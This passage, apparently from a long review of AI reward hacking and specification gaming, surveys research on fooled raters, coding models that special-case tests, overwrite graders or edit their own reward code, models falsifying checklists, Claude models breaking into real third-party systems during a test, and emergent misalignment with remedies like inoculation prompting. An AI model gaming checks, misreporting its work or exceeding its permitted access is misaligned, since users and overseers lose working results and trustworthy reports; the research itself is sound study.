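where p is the fraction of the pool that is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving the chatbot further from its starting point can't raise this limit, but it can lead to over-optimisation. Extra comparisons also bring diminishing returns. If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

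The predicted pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments. This is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas reward models are useful because they can generalise to answers that nobody has compared.

### Fooled raters and unfamiliar behaviour

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ratings were correct by definition, so any mistake had to come from the smaller reward model. When people provide the ratings, the ratings can be wrong too.

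The best-known case comes from the same project as the backflipping robot. The researchers wanted a simulated hand to grasp a ball, and the raters watched it from a single camera angle. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes how the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to grasp it, and the raters approved. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour, and more ratings from the same camera would have reinforced it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

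Christiano and colleagues also describe a failure in which the ratings were correct. In some experiments, they replaced the human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, and they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

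The researchers explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed during training while the comparisons did not. Beginners at Pong lose most points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won. Endless rallies would have been unlike anything in those clips.

Krakovna and colleagues count both errors in the feedback and errors in the reward model's generalisation as causes of specification gaming. This describes the agent reasonably well, since its reward was wrong in either case, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with the reward model. In the grasping task, the reward model could have accurately learned misspecified ratings, while in Pong it generalised badly from ratings that were correct but incomplete.

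A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask the usual raters to judge the suspicious behaviour. If they dislike it but the reward model scores it highly, the reward model is wrong. If they approve, someone with a better view needs to check. In the example of the hand, a second camera angle would have provided that view.

### InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting

InstructGPT's developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested choosing a less closely monitored part of the store, hiding food in clothes, and bribing or threatening an employee.

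In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues call this answer only a "possible example". They speculate that InstructGPT was trained mostly on innocent questions, where informative answers do no harm. The goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" would then have earned about the same reward. On this account, the feedback was correct but underspecified, and the model learned the wrong goal.

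The other explanation is that the raters would have preferred this answer. Ouyang and colleagues had told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they rated answers for training. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation because they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. So, by their own account, the training instructions differed from what they wanted. If the raters followed those instructions when rating answers to requests for help with crimes, the feedback was misspecified and the chatbot did what it had been trained to do.

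The published figures are inconclusive. Ouyang and colleagues marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, about 2,300, as containing sensitive content. The raters therefore probably saw some similar prompts, but a prompt with sensitive content isn't necessarily a request for help with a crime. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed, in a private message to Shah and colleagues, that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions were noisy, with some raters preferring such answers and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore left the diagnosis open.

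The shoplifting answer would look the same whether it came from the raters' choices, the reward model or the chatbot's own generalisation. The missing evidence is in the training record. Someone with access to it could check which answers raters chose for similar requests, and could run the shoplifting answer and a polite refusal through the reward model. If raters had preferred refusals but the reward model scored the advice higher, the fault would lie in the reward model. If raters had preferred refusals and the reward model also scored the refusal higher, the most likely cause would be the chatbot's own generalisation, particularly if such questions were rare in its reinforcement learning.

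Ouyang and colleagues were more willing to explain two of InstructGPT's other faults. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect it hedged because they had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the reward model picked up this preference. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. They attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. If they are right, fixing the first fault would require different rating instructions, while fixing the second would require more prompts with false premises.

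### Repairs at each stage

Better ratings help when raters can't see or know enough to judge correctly, or when their instructions ask for the wrong thing. The white lines worked because they let raters judge something they couldn't judge before. A similar fix would not have helped the Pong agent, because its ratings were already perfect.

Developers can also change the comparisons to weaken a particular shortcut. Singhal and colleagues removed some of them so that longer answers no longer won more often. The effects varied greatly:

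- On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The chatbot's answers became shorter than before reinforcement learning, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard chatbot's answers 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. It had apparently learned little besides length.
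- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62.

Another approach added easy comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to some other prompt. This weakened the correlation with length in all three datasets without lowering accuracy, presumably because the reward model had to rely more on what the answers were about. The resulting chatbots were better than the standard one on Stack, about equal on WebGPT and worse on RLCD.

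Fresh comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers address the Pong problem, because raters see the unfamiliar answers that training produces and can correct the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat their second and third steps to do this, although most of their own comparisons used answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Fresh comparisons can't correct a mistake that raters don't notice, and they arrive only after the system has produced the new behaviour. This delay is usually acceptable when a chatbot pads an answer in training, but not when an agent's first exploit does serious damage.

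Limiting optimisation keeps the chatbot close to answers that the reward model can judge fairly well, without changing the ratings or the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. It could avoid the decline, but it didn't produce better answers at any given distance from the starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

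Stricter limits can also prevent real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but lengths on the other two datasets barely changed. The simulated raters preferred the standard chatbot's answers on all three datasets.

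## Coding models that cheat on tests

Programmers check code with tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare its outputs with the expected answers. Tests are also useful for training coding models, because they can score thousands of programs without a human judge. But a program can pass its tests without doing what the programmer wanted.

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and one test mistakenly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails that test. A model can cheat by adding a line that returns 20 for exactly those inputs, which programmers call special-casing. Even if every test is correct, a model can cheat by writing a function that stores the expected answers instead of computing them. That function would pass every test but fail on almost any other input.

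A coding model may cheat on tests because training rewarded passing them, so it learned to pass them by any means. This is the same explanation as for the racing boat, and it is often plausible, but the cheating alone doesn't show that it is correct. In one experiment, a model cheated more after training on examples in which every answer was honest.

### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, brought the problem wide attention. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3 model. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs. All 39 came from three tasks:

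| Task | Runs with cheating | Total runs | Typical cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a small, heavily used program faster | 6 | 24 | Overwriting the grader's timer, or copying the grader's answer |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems | 12 | 28 | Changing the evaluator so that it always gives a perfect score |
| Make a fine-tuning script faster | 21 | 21 | Computing the answer beforehand and storing it |

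METR counted no cheating in the other 55 runs. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, cheating occurred in less than about 0.7% of runs, a rate more than 43 times lower than on RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to that option. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software connecting the model to the tasks was different.

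A small replication got similar results. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about speeding up training. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but a more situational instruction reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

A public tracker from the security startup Gray Swan includes a test of how often agents cheat, and the rates for newer models vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

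Even the lowest of these rates could matter for an agent that works all day. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of the situations where it could has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred of them, if the situations are independent. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that this was still the lowest rate on the benchmark, compared with 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's researchers, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep the cheating under control.

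Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes any action that goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to search the records of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, has a separate category for agents that use information they wouldn't have in the realistic setting a test imitates. An agent that finds a published fix for a bug and copies it might fall into this category even if it didn't tamper with the tests.

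### Two things called reward hacking

All these rates describe what models do when given a task, not what earned reward in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) argues that people use "reward hacking" for two different phenomena and often conflate them.

The post distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. Misspecified-reward exploitation is specification gaming of a training reward, as with the racing boat and the block-flipping robot. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt.

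| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the model score well on? | The reward function used in training | A measure the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
| Whose intention does it fail? | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training optimise the model for that measure? | Yes | Not necessarily |

Special-casing is task gaming, and so are some stranger cheats in the post. METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a finished reference model and add random noise to its parameters to imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Another model changed how Python compares two objects so that the comparison always returned true, so every test passed. Task gaming can also occur without code tests. When a prompt said that a haiku would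 be graded on its syllables and its number of nature words, one response consisted largely of the words "tree" and "leaf" repeated.

An observer can recognise any of these as task gaming from a record of the task. To recognise misspecified-reward exploitation, the observer would also need to know the reward function the model was trained on and the one the developers would have wanted, because the term describes how the model's behaviour relates to both.

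Suppose two companies' coding models produce the same special-cased function. The first company rewarded any program that passed its tests, and special-casing was common in its training runs. The second company had careful reviewers who rejected every special case, but it also rewarded its model for persisting with very hard problems, and that persistence carried over to problems with no honest solution. Both models are gaming the task, but only the first was rewarded for doing so in training. Making the tests harder to game wouldn't fix the second company's problem, because its reviewers already rejected special cases.

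The post criticises a paper that overlooks this difference. The paper explains specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrates it by showing that language models cheat at chess, without examining how those models were trained. The experiments are fine, but a reader could easily take them as evidence about the models' training objectives. The same caution applies to Gray Swan's comment, quoted by TechRadar, that reward hacking is "often learned in training". That may well be true, but tracking finished models can't show whether it is. METR also suspected flawed rewards in training, and in the comments the post's author replied that this was plausible but not fully supported by METR's results.

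### Each one without the other

If training rewards passing tests, a model may learn to special-case them and then do the same for users. The two behaviors often occur together, but each sometimes occurs without the other.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives sycophancy and deception as examples of reward exploitation without task gaming. A chatbot that flatters users because a reward model favoured flattery has exploited a flawed reward, but it hasn't cheated on any task in the prompt. A more harmless example is a chatbot that overuses the word "genuinely" because the reward model slightly preferred it. Developers can also cause this kind of exploitation if they base part of the reward on the verdict of a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The model can then get a higher reward by no longer writing down its bad intentions, whether or not it still acts on them.

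For the opposite case, the post cites a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Researchers generated two sets of documents, one in which a fictional Claude never engaged in reward hacking and one in which it often did. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating any cheats. After further training on the second set, models gamed tasks more, although no reward function had ever reinforced that behavior.

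Two of the post's other suggestions are speculative. Correct rewards could teach a model to persist in a way that leads it to cheat when a task is too hard, as with the second company above. Training a model to be eager to please might have a similar effect, even if no training conversation contained a task it could game. If either suggestion is right, developers would have to change the disposition itself, for instance by making models more willing to admit they can't do a task.

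The distinction is less clear for a model that seeks reward for its own sake. Such a model could infer how its training scores answers and treat the score as a test to pass, so exploiting the reward would itself be a kind of task gaming. The post's author knew of no confirmed reward seeker and recommends keeping the terms separate. Anthropic has since deliberately trained models to behave somewhat like reward seekers.

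### Training on honest answers only

The most striking evidence that task gaming doesn't need a flawed reward comes from Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They set out to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest solutions. The method had three steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with their tests, one of which was always wrong. An added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
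2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and chose honest ones. A language model judged which answers were honest, and the researchers removed any cheats that remained. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning followed by an honest solution.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests, so that each example looked like a response to an ordinary request. Then they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

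The researchers call the third step re-contextualisation because it moves a response from the context that produced it into a different one. As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-4o-mini on honest answers with the instruction left in place.

They then tested both copies on new problems from the same collection. The control cheated less often than the original model, as expected after training on honest answers, but the re-contextualised copy cheated significantly more often than the original.

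The researchers also trained a copy entirely on cheating answers, with the instruction left in place. The re-contextualised copy cheated nearly as much, though it had never seen a cheating answer in training. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because, as a commenter pointed out, a model trained on cheating with the instruction in place may mainly learn to follow the instruction. A copy trained on re-contextualised cheating answers cheated the most.

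### What the reasoning passed on

The answers were honest, but the instruction had influenced the reasoning before them. For example, in its reasoning about the smallest-number problem, GPT-4o-mini noticed that the test required 20 instead of 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then decided to write the correct logic first. Its function returned the smallest number, so the example passed the filter and went into the training data.

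A commenter objected that if all the reasoning looked as suspicious as the published extracts, the result would be only slightly surprising, because the supposedly clean data would be full of thoughts about cheating. The researchers replied that most of the reasoning did not look that suspicious. Of ten examples drawn at random, they judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious. Across the whole set, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned tests, 32% expressed an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

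The commenter still thought these were large shares, and the reply doesn't really answer the objection. But the researchers didn't claim that the data was free of bias. They concluded that the reasoning carried the tendency to cheat, and that training should reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. They were surprised that the reasoning could outweigh the final answers even when the final answer in every example was honest.

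The researchers tested one alternative explanation, subliminal learning. Earlier work had found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits. They expected this to work only between copies of the same base model, so they trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after re-contextualised training than after ordinary training on the same answers, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect. It may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

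The mixed results make sense if training changed both how often a model considers gaming the tests and how often it then does so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model considers gaming the tests in 20% of problems and does so in half of those, so it cheats in 10% of all problems. If training on the reasoning traces raises the first figure to 50% and the honest answers lower the second to 30%, the model cheats in 15% of problems. A model that already considered gaming the tests in 90% of problems would start with a cheating rate of 45%. If training leaves the 90% unchanged and lowers the second figure to 30%, the rate falls to 27%.

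Another commenter suggested why training might change the reasoning more than the answers. A model may start with weaker tendencies towards particular kinds of reasoning than towards particular kinds of answer, so a little training shifts the reasoning more easily. The model would then keep its answers consistent with the reasoning it has just written.

The direct test would be to train on the answers without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be very informative. If the extra cheating disappeared, that would strongly support their explanation.

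The labels may also have been imperfect, since a language model did most of the filtering. The researchers searched the examples by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two finished programs and nobody needed to judge whether the choice was a cheat. However, both versions involve the same kind of small coding problem. The researchers also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally train them this way.

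### Why none of the three categories fits

The comparison with the CoinRun agent shows why goal misgeneralization isn't a good fit for the re-contextualised model. The label sounds right because the model is competent, does something its designers didn't want, and was trained only on correct answers.

Unlike the original CoinRun levels, the training data here separated the intended goal from the learned one. Every problem came with a wrong test, so a program that solved the problem could not pass all the tests, and the training answer always solved the problem. Azarbal and colleagues note this difference from goal misgeneralization. Adding more such problems would therefore not be an obvious remedy, because the model was already trained only on them.

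Shortcut learning doesn't fit either, for a related reason. The X-ray classifier did well until the link between hospital and diagnosis changed. The new coding problems came from the same collection as the training problems and had the same kind of wrong test, so no accidental correlation had stopped holding. A rule that special-cased the tests would have done badly on the training data too.

A commenter argued that there was a distribution shift because the researchers filtered out cheating answers for training but not when they tested the model. The answers did differ in this way, but a distribution shift normally means a change in the inputs a system receives. Filtering out bad answers was just how the researchers made their labels correct.

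Whether the cheating counts as specification gaming depends on how much of each training example the specification covers. The usual test is to score the bad behaviour with the training feedback. By that test, the feedback didn't reward cheating, because no cheating answer was ever a training target. But this kind of training makes every word of an example more likely, including the reasoning. If the specification covers the whole example, then the feedback did reward thinking about how to pass wrong tests, and the labels were perfect only for the answers, which the researchers had filtered.

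That reading explains the result fairly well, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that one could assign an implicit reward function to any training process. Any unwanted behaviour would then count as exploiting that function, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. It seems better to say that the outcomes were correctly specified but the reasoning was not, and to accept that the model learned to cheat from feedback that never favoured cheating itself.

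The case also doesn't match the formal account of goal misgeneralization, in which training finds one of two functions that score equally well. On this data, an honest model should score higher than one that cheats, but training on 146 examples evidently stopped well before reaching that higher score. One commenter expected much longer training on the same data to eventually lower the cheating rate, possibly to near zero. If so, the extra cheating would be a temporary stage of training, and none of the three categories describes such a failure.

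### Turning the method around

If training a model on honest answers, without the cheating-encouraging prompt that produced them, makes it cheat more, the reverse might make it cheat less. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner et al., 2025) tests this idea. The researchers generate responses with a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, score them with the usual reward, and then train the model as though it had been responding to a more permissive prompt.

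For example, a developer can tell a model to write a program and never hard-code the tests. The developer then trains the model on that program, but changes the instruction to say that it should do anything to pass the tests. If the model didn't cheat, it practices honesty even when the prompt permits cheating. If it cheated and the reward function mistakenly gave the program a high score, training at least links the cheating to a prompt that allowed it rather than to an ordinary request.

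The researchers tried this on basic Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. They selected GPT-4.1-mini's answers by the number of visible tests passed, which directly favoured cheating. Ordinary training on the selected answers raised the share of cheating solutions to as much as 33%. With the reversed prompts, the share was about 11%, and more than 53% of solutions were correct.

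Recontextualization also worked outside coding. In one experiment, a reward model penalised lies only when a lie detector caught them, and the detector missed 30% of lies. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the researchers generated answers with an instruction to be honest and then removed the instruction for training, deception fell slightly. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* also reports success against sycophancy and against models that overwrite the function meant to evaluate them.

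The main objection to recontextualisation is that it can do worse than ordinary training when the training signal is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualisation reduced it only to 6.0% and achieved a lower true reward (1.71 against 1.90). When a reader raised this, the researchers replied that they had never claimed the method was always harmless. They said it still lets the model improve considerably, and by more than a penalty strong enough to prevent gaming does. But developers don't always know how good their training signal is, so they can't easily tell in advance whether recontextualisation will help.

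The method also requires some idea of what might go wrong, though a vague one can be enough. In a test with chat tasks, a general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than naming the specific cheat for each task. Training on responses that don't do what the prompt asks can make the model somewhat worse at following instructions, and the researchers found some decreases.

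Changing the prompts stopped the cheating, even though the reward stayed the same and plainly favoured cheating. This matters for telling failures apart because it shows that a successful remedy doesn't by itself identify the cause. Someone who saw only that the new prompts worked might conclude that the reward had never been flawed.

### What a developer can learn from its own training records

Outsiders who want to know why a model misbehaves usually can't see how the company trained it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents, in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyse training data. Developers already have this access, and Anthropic's assessment of four incidents, published in September 2026, gives a good idea of how much it helps.

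In each incident, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test built by an outside partner. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real third parties' systems. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what had happened. The models were trying to complete the exercise by means nobody had intended, much like a coding model that changes its tests.

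In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

Experiments with the recorded runs had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted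 the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

This diagnosis of the behaviour required access to the model but not to its training. To look for the cause, Anthropic searched its training records for milder versions of the same reasoning, in which a model recognised a constraint and then gave reasons not to follow it. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The most common reason, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation.

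Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic infers that its training environments weren't directly encouraging the behaviour. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest explanation, that training rewarded biased reasoning and so the model did more and more of it. It is weaker evidence that training played no part, because the perfect-labels experiment shows that a model can learn things from its training examples that you wouldn't predict from their final scores. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't know how closely the mild reasoning in training is related to the severe kind in the incidents.

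In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer-use tasks, where the surroundings really were simulated. Some of the tasks were broken, so the intended solution wasn't available. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

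If that is right, part of the failure resembles shortcut learning, since "this is a simulation" was a safe guess in training but a harmful one on the open internet. The willingness to do harm in a supposed simulation would need a separate explanation. It might have come from broken tasks that rewarded improper solutions, which would be specification gaming. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a few days before the assessment, says that in the spring the company had flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems including exploitable rewards and broken tasks. The company suspected that these problems had contributed to the incidents but did not think they were the only cause. Its evidence included a separate experiment in which training on exploitable environments led to much wider misbehaviour.

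Developers can test causes by rerunning part of the training with something changed, whereas searching old records can only reveal correlations. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 when the versions split. It was 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra environments.

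This is the strongest causal evidence in the assessment, and Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left an early set of such environments out of Mythos 5's training. The company had worried that they made the model lazy, and employees had found the version without them more usable. But the comparison is evidence about what reduces biased reasoning, not about what caused it. A model might have learned the habit from flawed rewards, from its pretraining text, or from correct rewards that taught it to persist, and the extra training could have helped in each case.

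Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause. It has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

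## Cheating in training that spreads to other behaviour

A language model that learns to cheat from a flawed reward can generalise from cheating to other misbehaviour that was never rewarded, whereas the racing boat only learned to circle for points.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They started with language models trained to be helpful but not to be honest or harmless, and gave them a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways:

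1. agreeing with a user's political views
2. flattering a user in a task that involves software tools
3. marking unfinished work as complete on a checklist, after some nudging
4. editing a checklist file so that the user believes the model did research tasks it never did
5. editing the code that calculates the model's own reward

On each of the first four tasks, the researchers collected many attempts, kept those with a high enough reward, and trained the model to imitate them. They used the fifth task only as a test. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, models trained on the milder forms of gaming "occasionally" went on to change their own reward function.

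The effect is hard to reproduce. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the series of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had been through ordinary training in honesty and harmlessness. With the original method, the model never edited its reward. In two of three runs, the researchers stopped after the second task because the model had found too few successful cheats to train on.

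They then changed how they collected the training examples. The model got up to five attempts at each task, saw its reward after each one, and reflected on how to do better. After training on the successful attempts, the model edited its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. It did so in tests that gave it one attempt and no chance to reflect.

Reflection also had a large effect without any training. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist file in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs when it could reflect and try again. Among stronger models, the rate reached 97%. This is task gaming without a flawed training reward, so a falsified checklist doesn't by itself show that earlier cheating had spread. But models edited their reward only after training on the milder cheats, not with reflection alone. This is some evidence of spread, although it comes from very few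 runs.

The tasks were also artificial. A model could earn a high reward only by gaming them, so every example it trained on was a cheat. In ordinary training, cheats would probably be a small share of successful attempts.

### Cheating in Anthropic's own coding environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models in coding environments that Anthropic used for its own production models and that contained real opportunities to cheat.

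*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers first made sure the model knew about certain cheats, either by putting hints in its prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented news articles and research papers. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those cheats worked.

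One cheat was to end the program before any test could run, while signalling that it had finished normally. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. The third was to interfere with a configuration file that the testing software loads. All three earned the reward for passing the tests, even though they didn't solve the problem.

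The coding reward depended only on passing tests. Once the models had learned to cheat, the researchers gave them six evaluations unrelated to passing code tests. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, and acted against human oversight, sometimes while pretending to share their developers' aims.

This kind of spread is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had already found it in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. Those models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers had deliberately chosen the bad examples used to train them, whereas the models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study came up with their own cheats because training rewarded cheating.

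### What ordinary safety training repaired

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the cheating models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this brought misbehaviour down to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools.

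A model that misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic tests might still misbehave in 14 after safety training, while a developer who tested it only in chats would see nothing wrong. The safety training was itself underspecified, because "behave well in chats" and "behave well everywhere" earn the same reward when every training prompt is a chat.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

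Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%, though this was about ten times the rate without the prompt. These experiments used supervised learning on bad examples, so the figures don't apply directly to models that learn to cheat through reinforcement learning.

### Telling the model that the cheat is allowed

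The most effective remedy in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study was inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, but doesn't change the reward. The developer then removes the instruction when people use the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude models.

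The models still learned to cheat because cheating still earned the reward, but the instruction changed what else they learned. Suppose a user asks for a working program and the model cheats on the tests. An assistant that respects the user's wishes wouldn't do this, so rewarding the cheat favours an assistant that doesn't respect them. But if the prompt says that passing the tests by any means is fine, a respectful assistant might cheat too, so rewarding the cheat doesn't push the model to become less respectful in general.

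Inoculation changes the request so that it matches what is rewarded. Its effect depends on what the model associates with cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to link cheating with broader misbehaviour. Giving the model permission to cheat in the prompt interrupts that link.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a related explanation in terms of surprise. Take a model that would cheat 2% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 60% of the time after a permissive one. In supervised learning, the usual loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Treating the cheat as a single outcome, these invented figures give

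−log(0.02) ≈ 3.9 and −log(0.60) ≈ 0.5.

The permissive prompt leaves much less loss for training to reduce, so there is less pressure to change the model in ways that affect its behaviour elsewhere.

Several of their experiments support this. Training with a prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The researchers think this may be because the prompt explained the apparent malice but not the coding habit. A similar-looking prompt that mentioned coding but not errors had no such effect, so changing the wording between training and testing wasn't enough to reduce the misalignment.

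They also taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. This is fairly direct evidence that the prompt works through what the model already expects.

### When inoculation also reduces the cheating

Inoculation can reduce the cheating itself if the training prompt asks for that particular cheat. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, entirely on programs that passed a visible test by storing its answer. During training, the prompts asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When prompted without those instructions after training, the model cheated less than one trained on the same programs with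 ordinary prompts. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training, presumably because it had still learned useful things about code from the cheating programs.

The two results are compatible because the prompts described different behaviours. Tan and colleagues' prompt described a malicious assistant, and the broad malice largely disappeared, while Wichers and colleagues described the cheat itself, which became less common. Their experiments also used fixed examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps finding new cheats and getting rewarded for them.

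The method also worked on a shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, and the others always had low or middling ones. During training, the researchers told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience. They then tested it without that instruction on reviews where the correlation was reversed. The best training prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model would otherwise have lost.

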